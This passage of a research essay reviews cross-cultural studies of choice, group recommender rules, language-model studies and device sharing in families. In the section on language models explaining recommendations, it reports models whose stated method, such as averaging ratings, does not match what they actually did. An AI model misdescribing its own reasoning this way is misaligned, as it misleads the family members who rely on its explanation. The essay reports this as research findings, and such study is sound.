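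The other three experiments tested who follows the norm. In one, 53 students at Stanford and 59 in Bangalore rated items, chose among them, and marked each choice as easy or difficult. For half of the students, drawings of eyes appeared beside the "easy" and "difficult" options as a subtle reminder of being watched. The Indian students' choices matched their ratings 75 percent of the time without the eyes and 68 percent with them. The American students' choices matched 83 percent of the time without the eyes and 87 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two countries without the eyes was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so this experiment does not clearly replicate the 2008 result.

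In the next experiment, 506 people typed out a paragraph, supposedly as a typing test. Some people's paragraph said that their society approves of people who follow their own preferences, and others' said that it disapproves of people who follow only their own preferences. They then made ten imaginary choices among shoes. Indians chose a pair they had rated highest 7.07 times after the first paragraph and 6.47 times after the second. Americans did so about equally often after either paragraph, 7.47 and 7.51 times. In the last experiment, 775 people received made-up feedback that their values were either typical of their country or unusual. Indians who were told their values were unusual, and so presumably wanted to fit in, followed their ratings 6.49 times, compared with 7.15 for those told their values were typical. The feedback again had no reliable effect on Americans.

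The typing test is relevant to the worry about entrenchment because reading a short text about what people approve of changed what participants did next. An assistant that regularly told the daughter that good decisions start from her own wishes might influence her in the same direction. But the Indian participants shifted by only about 0.6 choices out of 10, a few minutes after reading, and they were choosing shoes they would not receive. The text also claimed to report what almost everyone in their country thinks, which may influence people more than an assistant's advice.

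*Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (2017) used nearly the same method, with drawings of faces, on 51 students in Japan and 42 at Columbia University. It scored each choice from 1 to 4 by how highly the student had rated the chosen item. Without faces, the Japanese students averaged 2.71 and the Americans 2.94. With faces, the Japanese average rose to 2.89, while the American average of 2.88 was not reliably different from the average without faces. Suggesting that other people were present therefore brought Japanese students' choices closer to their own preferences, whereas a similar cue had moved Indian students' choices away from theirs.

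The proposed explanation is that in Japan a person's sense of their own preferences becomes active when others are around. A follow-up survey of 376 Japanese and 372 Americans gives this some support. The Japanese worried less than the Americans about looking inconsistent in front of others, so they probably weren't trying to look consistent for the faces. The differences are small, and 18 of the 42 students at Columbia were of East or South Asian background, which makes them an odd sample of American independence. Still, the evidence from Japan counts against a designer's expectation that bringing the family into a conversation will make "interdependent" users set aside their own likes, though evidence from India supports it.

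### Choices made by mothers

In these experiments people chose for themselves, even if someone seemed to be watching. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) studied what happens when somebody else chooses. In their first study, children aged seven to nine worked on word puzzles. Some picked the puzzles themselves, while others were told that the experimenter or their mother had picked them. In the second study, classmates or unfamiliar children made choices for them in a computer game. The researchers measured intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

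The Anglo American children were less motivated when anyone else chose for them, whether an adult or another child. The Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted chose, such as their mother or classmates. Hernandez and Iyengar later used such results to build a theory, in *What Drives Whom?*, that people from interdependent cultures tend to experience agency as something a group exercises. The theory goes some way beyond the evidence, because it is ordinary for a mother to pick a puzzle for her eight-year-old, and nobody in the experiment talked a decision over. The result suggests that the child might accept a decision her family made, and even pursue it with enthusiasm, but it can't show whether she would rather have had a say in it.

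Related experiments examine how being made to choose affects people. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan, Savani and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on the choice mind-set, a tendency to see behaviour as a matter of choice. Researchers can induce it by having people list the choices they made yesterday instead of the things they did. People in this state think more about how options differ and support policies that widen individual freedom. In one study, people who had made trivial choices felt less empathy for a poor child. In another, negotiators who had recalled their past choices were less easily stopped by an ultimatum and got better terms.

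Assistants lay out options and ask which one the user prefers, many times a day for some people, so single-user design could plausibly strengthen the private self in this way. If it did, the daughter might think less about her mother's loneliness and hold out longer against her father. But the review covers brief exercises, none of them with AI assistants. It reports that the idea of choice had less effect in India in the empathy study, and that researchers had rarely compared these effects across cultures.

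### Who should hear the news, and who should decide

Surveys can at least cover more serious decisions than choosing a pen. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured, and asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and that they would probably die. They also asked whether the patient, the family or the doctor should mainly decide about life support.

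| Percent who thought that | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should hear the diagnosis | 87 | 88 | 65 | 47 |
| the patient should hear that they will probably die | 69 | 63 | 48 | 35 |
| the patient should decide about life support | 65 | 60 | 41 | 28 |

Fifty-seven percent of Korean Americans and 45 percent of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide. At least 90 percent of every group thought the family should hear the news, but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should hear it too.

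An assistant that used these figures to guess a person's view would often be wrong. If it assumed that every European American wanted the patient to decide and every Korean American wanted the family to, it would be wrong about 35 percent of the first group and 43 percent of the second. For Mexican Americans, even the most common answer, the family, would be wrong for more than half. Views within groups also varied with religion and education. Among European Americans, 73 percent of Protestants and 59 percent of others wanted the patient to decide. Among Korean Americans, 32 percent of those with more schooling chose the patient, compared with 19 percent of those with less.

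Wanting information also turned out to be separate from wanting the final say. Mexican Americans who used more English and had more Anglo friends were more likely than others to want the patient to hear the diagnosis (83 percent against 60), but no more likely to want the patient to decide (36 percent against 42, a difference that could be chance). So an assistant can't infer that someone who asks for all the facts about a decision also wants to make it alone.

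Such attitudes can change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues note that 90 percent of American doctors in a 1961 survey did not tell patients they had cancer, while by 1979 about 97 percent made a policy of telling them. Their own respondents were elderly people from one city answering about an imaginary patient, and the wording made them pick one main decision-maker even if they preferred to share the decision. They recommend that doctors ask each patient whether they want to hear the news and take part in decisions or leave both to their family, and then respect the answer. Whether a patient can hand over a decision like this is a question for medical ethics.

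Most studies of what people want from AI have examined how they want to relate to the AI itself. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six imagined systems, such as one that runs a home or one that protects wildlife, and rated how important it was to control that system and to feel connected to it.

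On a five-point scale, Chinese respondents rated control 3.72 on average, compared with 4.21 for European Americans and 4.08 for African Americans. The order reversed for connection, which Chinese respondents rated 3.81, African Americans 3.13 and European Americans 2.61. Chinese respondents were also much more inclined to want an AI with feelings, some autonomy and a role in social situations. Cultural group explained about a third of the variation in these answers, the largest difference in the survey. The difference on control was the smallest, at about 5 percent of the variation, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale.

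No question in the survey covered whether an AI should consult the user's parents, which is a separate matter from wanting to feel connected to it. A Chinese user might want a warm assistant that belongs to her alone. Ge and colleagues also note that their samples were small and differed in age, sex and income, that their measures were new, and that they don't know whether the answers predict what people do with real products. To study joint decisions, researchers would use Blackhall's distinction and ask account holders and their relatives separately whom an assistant should inform, whom it should consult and whose refusal should stop it. They would repeat these questions for money, health, work and daily chores.

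### Nationality as a measure of the self

Most of these studies compare nations or ethnic groups and explain the difference by how their members see themselves. In the 2008 experiments, the researchers did not measure whether the Mumbai students had more interdependent self-construals than the Californians. Where researchers have measured such traits, the results often don't fit the explanation. In 2002 Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier pooled decades of surveys on individualism and collectivism. European Americans were on average more individualistic and less collectivistic than other people, but they were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans, the groups theorists had most often used as the contrast. Vignoles and colleagues likewise note that the usual questionnaires on self-construal frequently fail to show the predicted differences between cultures.

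One response is that the questionnaires are poor. People may rate themselves against their neighbours, so that a Japanese respondent who is less dutiful than her sisters calls herself independent. Savani and colleagues respond instead that models of agency exist in institutions, products and everyday situations rather than as traits inside individuals, and that they shape behaviour without necessarily showing up in self-descriptions. That may be right, and an assistant used every day would then be one of the things that carry such a model. But it also makes the theory harder to test. If a difference in pen choices is both the evidence for a conjoint model and what the model is meant to explain, the argument is circular without another measure of the model.

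There have been few replications. The 2015 experiments are the closest to a replication of the 2008 ones, and they share a lead author. Replications are better documented for Savani, Markus and colleagues' *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010), five studies in which Indians were less likely than Americans to see the same actions as choices. FORRT's entry of the same name, in an online record of replications, lists three attempts with new data. One succeeded, with averages nearly identical to the original, one failed, and one had mixed results.

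The 2018 replication, which had mixed results, tested a narrower finding. In the original study, Indian participants classed 71 percent of actions involving other people as choices, compared with 61 percent of purely personal actions. The replication found a similar difference across its whole international sample but none among its 122 Indian participants, who classed 63 percent of both kinds of action as choices. The broad claim that Indians and Americans differ in what they call a choice has therefore held up better than the claim that other people's involvement makes an action feel more like a choice to Indians.

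### Reading wants from choices and from chats

Suppose a shopping assistant saw only which pen each student in the fourth study took, and recorded it as that student's favourite. It would have been correct for 84 percent of the Californians and 62 percent of the Mumbai students. An assistant that saw only the ratings and ordered the top-rated pen would have ordered a different pen from the one the student took for the other 16 percent of Californians and 38 percent of Mumbai students. The experiment can't show which pen these students would have endorsed on reflection, because nobody asked them.

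What people say in private chats is closer to the ratings than to the choice. The daughter might tell her assistant at midnight that she wants the job, and tell her parents at dinner that she will stay. She may be staying out of fear, or she may have decided that her liking for the job should not settle the matter. The pen studies make the second explanation plausible, because students with clear preferences chose against them even when little was at stake. But none of the studies measured fear, so they can't rule it out. And if *What Counts as a Choice?* is right, some people may not think of staying at home as a choice. They would never state it as a preference, so a memory system that stores only preferences would not record it.

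Blackhall's advice to doctors applies quite well to an assistant. Before helping the daughter decide, it could ask how she wants to make this decision. It could then store her reason separately from her preference and her decision, so that she can correct the reason later without losing the rest. The assistant should record her answer as applying only to the job offer, because she may want her parents' help with a move but not with a medical test. It should ask when she is alone, as Blackhall's interviewers did, because she may give her father's answer instead of her own if he is reading along.

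## Experiments with systems that recommend to groups

An assistant that has asked each member of a family separately what they want still has to combine the answers into one suggestion. Researchers have worked on that step since the late 1990s, mostly for music, films, restaurants and trips. Their programs, called group recommender systems, suggest something that several people will watch, hear or eat together. One of the earliest, MusicFX, chose the radio station in a company gym from the ratings of whoever was exercising at the time.

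### Merging profiles or merging suggestions

*Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) describes two designs. The first merges the members' individual profiles into one group profile and looks for items that suit it. The second works out recommendations or predicted ratings for each person and merges those. For instance, it can put everybody's top two films on one list and let the group choose, or it can predict how each person would rate every film and combine the predictions into a single ranking.

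A group profile gives members something to look at and argue about, and the system doesn't have to keep a record on each of them. But nobody can tell from the merged profile whose tastes went into it. This design resembles the unitary household model, which has one set of preferences for the whole family. The other design, like the collective model, keeps members' preferences separate until it merges them at the last step, so a member who loses out can see where it happened. Felfernig and colleagues call for more research on how the two designs compare for different kinds of group.

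### One family, three films

Both designs need an aggregation strategy, a rule that turns several people's ratings into one choice. Suppose a mother, a father and their daughter rate three films from 1 to 10.

| Film | Mother | Father | Daughter | Average | Lowest | Highest | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.7 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

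The average strategy picks film A, which has the highest mean rating. The least misery strategy picks B, the film whose lowest rating is highest, on the theory that a group is only as happy as its unhappiest member. The most pleasure strategy picks C, which has the highest single rating, although only the mother likes it much.

Average without misery drops every film that somebody rated below a threshold and then averages the ratings of the rest. With a threshold of 4, film A stays in and wins. With a threshold of 5, only B is left, so the result depends on the choice of threshold. The Borda count uses only the order of each person's ratings. A film gets no points for last place on someone's list, one for second and two for first. A wins because it is the father's favourite and everyone else's second choice.

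These rules all have known weaknesses. Under the average, a person with unusual tastes can lose every time. The average also treats everyone's 7 as equal, although a 7 from someone who dislikes most films may be higher praise than a 9 from someone who enjoys everything. The Borda count avoids this problem by using only each person's ranking, but it then ignores how strongly people feel. Least misery lets one person block a film that everybody else loves, and it can leave a family with something that nobody hates but nobody really likes.

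Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the daughter lowers her rating of A to 1 and raises B to 10, B wins by 23 points to 19. If she instead raises her rating of A because her parents love it, the system counts their enjoyment twice, which is the same error as in the job offer sum.

### Choosing television for other people

Masthoff (2004), in *Group modeling*, tested which rules people use when they choose for a group. Thirty-nine computing students saw the ratings that John, Mary and Adam had supposedly given to ten video clips. The students said which clips the three should watch together if there was time for one clip, for two, and so on up to seven. John and Mary had similar tastes, and Adam often felt the opposite. For example, John and Mary each gave clip A a 10, and Adam gave it a 1.

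Seven students' choices exactly matched the average strategy, five matched least misery and five matched average without misery. Another six followed least misery almost to the end. Nearly everyone started with a clip rated 9, 9 and 8, and put clip A late or left it out. One student who included it explained that they "might as well please two out of three". So people care about sparing others a bad time, but they don't agree on a rule for doing it.

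Ten students at least once chose a clip ahead of another that somebody liked more and nobody liked less. Eight of them chose a clip with ratings of 6, 6 and 5 ahead of one with ratings of 6, 9 and 7. Two students said they had considered how far apart the ratings were. Some people will apparently accept less enjoyment for a group to keep it more equal, which none of the five rules takes into account.

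For 21 of the students, Masthoff described Adam as the 81-year-old grandfather of the group, expecting them to defer to him. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of the other students, and one student gave Adam's scores less weight because of his age. Masthoff considered this part of the experiment unsuccessful. With about 20 students in each group, it could have detected only a large effect, and British computing students in their twenties are a poor guide to families that defer to a grandfather.

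In Masthoff's second experiment, 22 university staff imagined watching clips with two friends and judged how satisfied each of the three would be with sequences chosen by different rules. Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them produced the best sequence, the only one for which no judge rated any member's satisfaction below 4 out of 7. Masthoff concluded that researchers could drop some of the rules, including least misery.

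That conclusion rests on little evidence. The least misery sequence and the winning one differed only in the last of their six clips, which was rated 6, 6 and 5 in the least misery sequence and 10, 3 and 7 in the winning one. Only seven or eight people judged each sequence. Their comments are more informative, because nearly all of them mentioned whether a person got to see a favourite clip. Over an evening of television, a system can make up for a clip one viewer hates by showing another that the same viewer loves. An assistant helping a family decide about a job in another city can't make up for a bad outcome this way, because the family is making a single decision.

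### Catching a companion's mood

The judges mostly treated the three viewers as if each sat alone, and only three mentioned that one person's mood might affect another's. Masthoff and Gatt (2006), in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment*, added this to the model. They call it emotional contagion, and one version of their equation is

S′_u = S_u + ζ · Σ (S_v − S_u)

S_u is how satisfied person u would be without the others' influence, and the sum runs over u's companions. The number ζ sets how strongly feelings spread, combining how easily u catches other people's moods with the kind of relationship they have. A negative ζ would describe a child who enjoys a treat less because her brother got a bigger one.

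Contagion can change which film a rule picks. Suppose the film ratings stand for satisfaction and ζ is 0.25 for everyone in the family. The daughter's 4 for film A rises to 4 + 0.25 × (5 + 5) = 6.5 because her parents' enjoyment lifts hers, and their 9s fall to 7.75. Film B's ratings become 6.25, 6.5 and 6.25, and film C's become 6.75, 5.5 and 4.75. The average, least misery and most pleasure strategies now all pick A. If a family's moods spread this easily, the choice of rule may matter less, but the assistant would have to know how much each person's mood depends on the others'.

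Masthoff and Gatt asked 24 students to imagine mildly enjoying a programme with a companion who either loved or hated it, and analysed 23 sets of answers. More students expected to be affected by a companion's delight if the companion was someone they respected, such as a grandfather or boss, or someone they shared everything with, than if the companion was an equal or someone they made deals with. When the companion hated the programme, only the person they shared everything with clearly differed from the others. The students were predicting their own feelings, and people tend to predict the direction of a change in feeling better than its size.

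Companions can also change what someone says they like. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may trust the group's judgment more than their own, which can change their private opinion, or they may want the group to like them, which mostly changes what they say in public. Masthoff and Gatt included both in their equations but did not test them. If a father tells his daughter that the company offering her a job is unreliable, she may agree because he knows the industry or because she wants to end the argument. A system that collects her rating in front of him can't determine her reason from the rating.

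### What a group choice gives away

A group recommendation can reveal a taste someone would rather keep private. Masthoff and Gatt asked 12 people to imagine that a disc jockey was choosing songs for their group by a known rule and had left out a song they really liked. When the rule was least misery, all 12 felt sure that somebody hated the song, with an average certainty of 6.5 out of 7. They were far less sure that most of the group hated it (2.25). The other rules did not produce this pattern, so Masthoff and Gatt recommend avoiding least misery where privacy matters.

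The problem would be worse in a family of three. If two people are plainly disappointed, everyone knows the third objected. If an assistant announced that "staying is the option nobody would hate", the daughter would learn that at least one of her parents would hate her leaving, which that parent may have chosen not to tell her. Masthoff and Gatt suggest adding an imaginary group member with its own tastes, so that people can blame it for odd choices. This might work for songs, but few families would let an imaginary member influence where their daughter lives.

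Users of a real system worried less about privacy. In 2000, O'Connor and co-authors added a group feature called PolyLens to MovieLens, a film recommendation website, and reported on the trial in 2001. Users formed groups by inviting each other. PolyLens found recommendations for each member, as *Adaptive Radio* describes, and merged them by least misery. Surveys after several weeks showed that users liked the system, and 93 percent preferred to let their group see their ratings.

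Masthoff and Gatt point out that PolyLens groups were usually close friends or people with similar tastes, and that most users belonged to only one group. Film ratings are easy to share, so the 93 percent figure is weak evidence about sharing financial or health information. Nobody compared least misery with another rule, so the trial doesn't show that it was a good choice.

Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, found barely any group recommenders in real use after more than 25 years of research. They doubt that friends choosing a film would each sign in to a special tool, enter their ratings and accept a ranked list when they could discuss it in a messaging app.

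### Language models applying a rule

Language models make a special tool unnecessary, since anyone can describe a group's wishes to an assistant and ask what to do. But the model may misapply a rule that a few lines of ordinary code would apply perfectly. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested this with four small models that can run on a user's own computer. The researchers generated 1,000 random groups with two, four or eight members and between 5 and 50 items to choose from. Each prompt explained one rule and asked the model for the winning item.

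Phi4, the largest of the models, was right 83 percent of the time, Mistral 73 percent, and Llama and Gemma 56 percent each. Mistral's score may be inflated, because it tended to name more items than necessary and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. Phi4 made almost no mistakes on problems with up to 80 ratings, but its accuracy fell to 40 percent on those with 400. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on problems with 100 or more ratings from 57 to 85 percent.

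The layout of the ratings also affected accuracy. With 200 ratings, Phi4 was right 53 percent of the time when the prompt listed everyone's ratings item by item, but only 24 percent when it listed them person by person. An assistant that drew on several people's stored memories would probably start with one list per person, so its developer would do well to regroup the ratings by item or use ordinary code for the arithmetic. Three people rating three films produce only nine ratings, and Phi4's results on small groups suggest it could handle that many in either layout.

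An assistant also has to explain its choice to the person who didn't get their way. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), the same three researchers gave four models ratings of 25, 50 or 75 items from 1,500 invented groups of four. This time they didn't specify a rule. Each model returned a top ten and explained, in terms a beginner could follow, how it chose the items.

The models' lists mostly resembled those of the additive strategy, which adds up the ratings and so ranks items as the average does. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, three of the models scored between 0.89 and 0.92 against the additive list with 25 items, while random lists scored 0.67. The fourth, Gemma3, came slightly closer to the list from the most pleasure strategy (0.95) than to the additive list (0.91), yet 74 percent of its explanations described its method as averaging the ratings.

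Other explanations were too vague to check. With 25 items, 76 percent of Llama's explanations included a statement like "I recommended the most popular items" without defining popularity. With 75 items, 64 percent of Mistral's explanations included a claim to have aimed for variety. The resemblance scores don't prove any single explanation false, because different rules often produce similar lists. But a father who asks why the assistant sided with his daughter needs the actual reason, and these models did not reliably give it. A system that applied a named rule in code could show him the calculation.

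### Matching the rule to the group

The best rule may depend on how a group's tastes are spread. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained a model to choose between rules for each group. They started with 1,152 human judgments of how fair, satisfying and agreeable a group recommendation was, and a larger model wrote reasons for the judgments. They then trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on both to predict how people would judge a new recommendation. For each group, the system tried six rules, had the model score each result five times and kept the rule with the best scores.

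The researchers then showed 284 people fictional groups of five friends choosing a restaurant. The friends had similar tastes, different tastes, one member with unusual tastes, or two camps. On a scale from −3 to 3, the model's picks averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for a rule in which members take turns choosing, 0.51 for adding up the ratings and 0.48 for least misery.

Individual answers varied widely, and the overall difference in fairness between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The model's advantage was clearer in groups split into two camps, where people judged its picks fairer than those chosen by adding up ratings. Taking turns scored slightly higher than the model on satisfaction (0.70 against 0.68), and a family can take turns without software.

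None of the 284 judges belonged to the groups they were judging. An outsider may call a result fair because the numbers look balanced, without knowing that the person who lost also lost last week. The training data also came from outsiders, so the model has learned how outsiders expect a group to react.

### Who picks the rule

*Consensus vs. Dissent* leaves the choice of rule to the software. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) examined how current assistants make that choice. Du gave 2,000 cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In each case, two people had rated five options. Half the cases used invented ratings and half used real film ratings from MovieLens. In 1,200 cases, adding up the ratings favoured one option and least misery favoured another.

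Each case came with three requests. In the first, the user asked only for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to check with the user first if reasonable methods disagreed. In the third, the user let the model choose a reasonable method and asked for a short explanation. The table gives percentages for the cases where the two rules disagreed.

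| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when the request did not mention the method | 93.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| Recommended one option when the user kept the choice of method | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended one option when the user handed over the choice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matched the highest sum, invented ratings, method not mentioned | 95.5 | 43.9 | 59.2 |
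| Matched the highest sum, invented ratings, choice handed over | 79.2 | 52.8 | 81.0 |
| Matched the highest sum, film ratings, method not mentioned | 55.6 | 26.9 | 60.9 |
| Matched the highest sum, film ratings, choice handed over | 58.3 | 40.5 | 86.0 |

When users told the models to leave the choice to them, the models nearly always explained which method led to which option and asked the user to decide. Without that instruction, they picked a winner more than nine times out of ten. Most people asking for a family recommendation won't think to mention aggregation methods, so the assistant will usually decide for them.

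The choice of model then affects who gets their way. In one case, the user rated the five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other person rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest sum, but the user rated it only 1 and the other person rated it 9, while both rated the fourth option 4. When the user left the choice to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended the third option and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended the fourth. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because the models got all 1,500 answers right in a separate test where Du told them which rule to use.

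Each model also gave inconsistent recommendations, so a daughter who disliked the first answer could sometimes get a different one by asking again. When Du sent the same prompt twice, the recommendation changed in 8 percent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 percent for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

The models also differed on when to consult the user. In some cases the two people had different favourites but both rules pointed to the same option. When told to check first if reasonable methods disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 still recommended an option in 65 percent of these cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 20 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 percent. Asking every time would be tiresome when choosing a film, but the more cautious behaviour seems better for a decision about a job, because two rules can agree and still leave out something the family cares about.

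Du's experiment is also limited as a guide to households because only one of the two people talks to the model. When the model offers a choice of rule, only that person can choose. In the film example, the daughter could ask for least misery and get film B, while either parent could ask for the average and get film A. To leave the choice with the family, an assistant would have to ask all three of them, preferably before anyone knew which rule favoured whom. Du's users supplied ratings, and conflicting instructions would raise different problems.

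### From films to family decisions

Nearly all of this research concerns choices that people forget within a week. A bad film only wastes an evening, so it is reasonable to choose one by averaging people's preferences. But if the daughter turns down the job, she may not get another offer like it, and her parents can't make it up to her by letting her choose the next film. Average without misery, which rules out anything that someone would find terrible, doesn't resolve such a decision if the daughter can't bear to stay and her mother can't bear for her to leave, because it rejects both options.

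Most of the rules also give every member the same weight. That may be right for friends choosing a restaurant, but in a family it could give an eight-year-old as much say over the budget as her parents, or give two parents twice as much say as their adult daughter over her own career. Masthoff, however, describes a tourist guide that gave extra weight to children and disabled visitors, and a "most respected person" rule that follows one member's ratings and uses the others' only to break ties. That rule came from research on who holds the television remote control, usually the oldest man present. Like weights copied from past spending, the rule would preserve any imbalance a family already has.

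The deeper difficulty is with the ratings themselves. A typical system asks each person separately how much they like each option, treats the answers as fixed, and then combines them arithmetically. The ratings therefore reflect individual preferences without regard to company, even though the recommendation is for a group. Masthoff notes that a teenager may be happy to watch a programme with younger siblings but not with friends, so the same programme needs a different rating for each audience. Ratings of options also can't record the daughter's wish that all three of them decide together.

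Group members can also form and revise their preferences during the discussion, as an observational study cited by Jannach and colleagues confirmed. *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) adds that existing datasets almost never record what a real group chose or how its members rated the choice together. Du's film ratings, for example, came from strangers who had rated the films separately. So there is little evidence on whether any of these rules predicts what a real family would decide after talking it over, or whether following the rule would make the family happier.

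Both essays propose software that supports the group's discussion instead of replacing it. Jannach and colleagues imagine an assistant in a group chat that sums up what people have said, identifies who hasn't spoken and calms arguments. CAJO divides the work among four roles, including a coach to help the group agree on how to decide and an arbiter to keep the process fair. Users of an earlier chat-based app for groups of tourists were generally satisfied with their choices. This is modest support for the idea, since choosing a museum seldom involves one person's authority over another.

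A discussion would suit the daughter's wish to decide together but would also expose her to pressure that a private rating avoids. The assistant could ask for her view first and let her choose how much of it to share. If her view changed during the discussion, the assistant could ask her afterwards, in private, whether her father had convinced her or she had given in.

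## Field studies of shared phones, speakers and accounts

Asking the daughter for her view in private works only if she has somewhere private to answer. Her mother might pick up the same phone an hour later, or her father might know the password because he set up the account. Manufacturers design most phones, speakers and accounts for one owner, but families and neighbours often use them together, and researchers have studied how they do so for about twenty years. They have found people who share devices willingly but still keep some things from the relatives who use them too.

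### Phones that several people use

In July 2006 the phone maker Nokia sent a research team to Uganda to study how people shared mobile phones. Chipchase's *What happens when people share an object* describes six practices the team identified. For instance, people pooled money to buy airtime, and phone owners acted as informal cash machines. Some people had somebody else operate the phone for them, so they didn't need to read or understand the menus. A grandson who types his grandmother's question into a chatbot does much the same for her, except that an assistant with memory may store the question as his.

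*Evaluating Shared Access* (Burrell, 2010) distinguishes a phone's purchaser, owner, possessor, operator and user, who may be five different people. Burrell found that people in rural Uganda used phones to meet social obligations and to police other people's conduct. Sharing gave preferential access to some people in need, such as the sick, but systematically excluded others, particularly women. In a talk that year, Burrell suggested thinking of phone sharing alongside gifts and other exchanges between people who know each other. This comparison helps explain the exclusion, because people who give gifts choose who receives them.

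Women in South Asia own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and their families expect them to share phones and to let relatives see what they do on them. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) is a qualitative study of how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh kept some privacy under these conditions. The women locked their phones or particular apps, deleted content, used private modes and avoided some uses of the phone. As the title suggests, a woman may think of privacy as a luxury for other people and still practise it every day, so a survey asking whether she wants privacy could easily produce the wrong answer.

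These habits would carry over to an AI assistant with mixed success. A lock on the app keeps relatives out, but they can see the lock. Deleting a conversation helps less if the assistant has already saved a note from it. Avoiding the assistant works, but then the woman gets no help. An activist quoted by the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian advocacy group, says, for example, that in poorer families with one old phone, women facing domestic violence are afraid to call a helpline because the number stays on the phone and the next person to use it can call back.

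A 2017 study by Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and co-authors found a similar tension in Bangladesh, where people shared devices but still wanted individual privacy. Some phones allow several accounts, but people rarely use them. Switching is awkward, and logging out before handing the phone to a relative suggests that the owner distrusts them or has something to hide. In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (2019), Ahmed, Haque and colleagues therefore built Nirapod (Bengali for "safe" or "protected"), a photo gallery that opens with either of two passwords. One opens only the photos the owner has marked as shared, and the other opens all of them. Both passwords go into the same login screen, and the two galleries look nearly identical, so a relative who knows the first password sees no sign of the second gallery.

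Twenty-one people in Dhaka tried the app for three weeks. Some said they could now hand over their phones confident that their private photos were safe. Others had trouble remembering two passwords or worried about typing the wrong one in front of somebody, though nobody did. Women faced more pressure than men to reveal their data, particularly to husbands, boyfriends or parents.

Most participants used the secret gallery more than the shared one. This may be weaker evidence about secrecy than it seems, because the secret gallery also contained the shared photos, so someone alone with the phone had little reason to open the other. The researchers also recruited partly through universities and their own contacts, and the app was in English, so the 21 participants were not representative of Bangladesh's population. Still, the design points to a problem for any household assistant. If the assistant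 told a father that something in his daughter's record was private, he would know there was something to ask her about.

### Homes with plenty of devices

Ahmed and colleagues describe device sharing as systemic in South Asia and incidental in American families. The American evidence comes mainly from a team at Google. In *She’ll just grab any device that’s closer*, Matthews, Liao and colleagues (2016) surveyed 99 US households about their devices, had 25 people keep a diary of sharing for 21 days, and interviewed 24 of the diarists. The team collected 228 stories about sharing a device or account from the interviews and sorted them into six types.

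| Type of sharing | What happens | Percent of stories | Percent of interviewees with such a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Somebody uses another person's device for a while | 47 | 100 |
| Mutual use | Two or more people regularly use the same device or account | 21 | 75 |
| Setup | One person sets up a device or account for another | 11 | 58 |
| Accidental | Somebody gets into an account its owner didn't mean to share | 9 | 42 |
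| Helping | One person does a task on another's device or account | 7 | 46 |
| Broadcasting | People look at or listen to something together | 4 | 29 |

The diarists lived in homes with an average of three phones and four computers, and borrowers usually had a similar device of their own. Nobody described a phone that two people used equally. The sharing can fairly be called "incidental" in the sense that these families could have managed without it. But the diarists recorded a median of 14 instances of sharing in three weeks, and phones accounted for 42 percent of the sharing. This surprised several of them, who had thought of their phones as personal. One father noticed that whenever the diary app asked him about sharing, his children were using his or his wife's phone. People who say that nobody else uses their assistant may likewise be overlooking shared use.

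Families shared for convenience and out of trust. Six households had common passwords that everyone knew. In 60 percent of the borrowing stories, the owner let the borrower use the device unsupervised. One woman shared openly with her spouse but kept her phone from her mother, who would have read her messages. A man married for two years said that he and his wife were still working out how to share things, and that he wasn't yet worried about sharing too much. Some participants shared more than they were comfortable with because refusing would have suggested distrust. Bangladeshis avoid logging out for the same reason.

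Sharing also exposed private information by accident. A mother and her teenage daughter shared a laptop but had separate accounts, and when the daughter forgot to log out, the mother looked through her browsing history. The mother wasn't sure whether her daughter knew. In 57 percent of the accidental cases, the owner did not fully trust the person who gained access.

Studies of this size can't establish how common any of this is. Matthews and colleagues chose diarists who had already reported sharing, so the median of 14 doesn't describe American households in general. They also heard from only one person per home, who could not report what relatives did unseen. Interviews can show that a practice exists, what reasons people give for it and how a design hinders them. The case of the mother and daughter shows that a forgotten logout can expose a teenager's activity to a parent, but estimating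 how often this happens would take a much larger survey. People with the most to hide from their families are the least likely to volunteer for such research, so it probably understates coercion.

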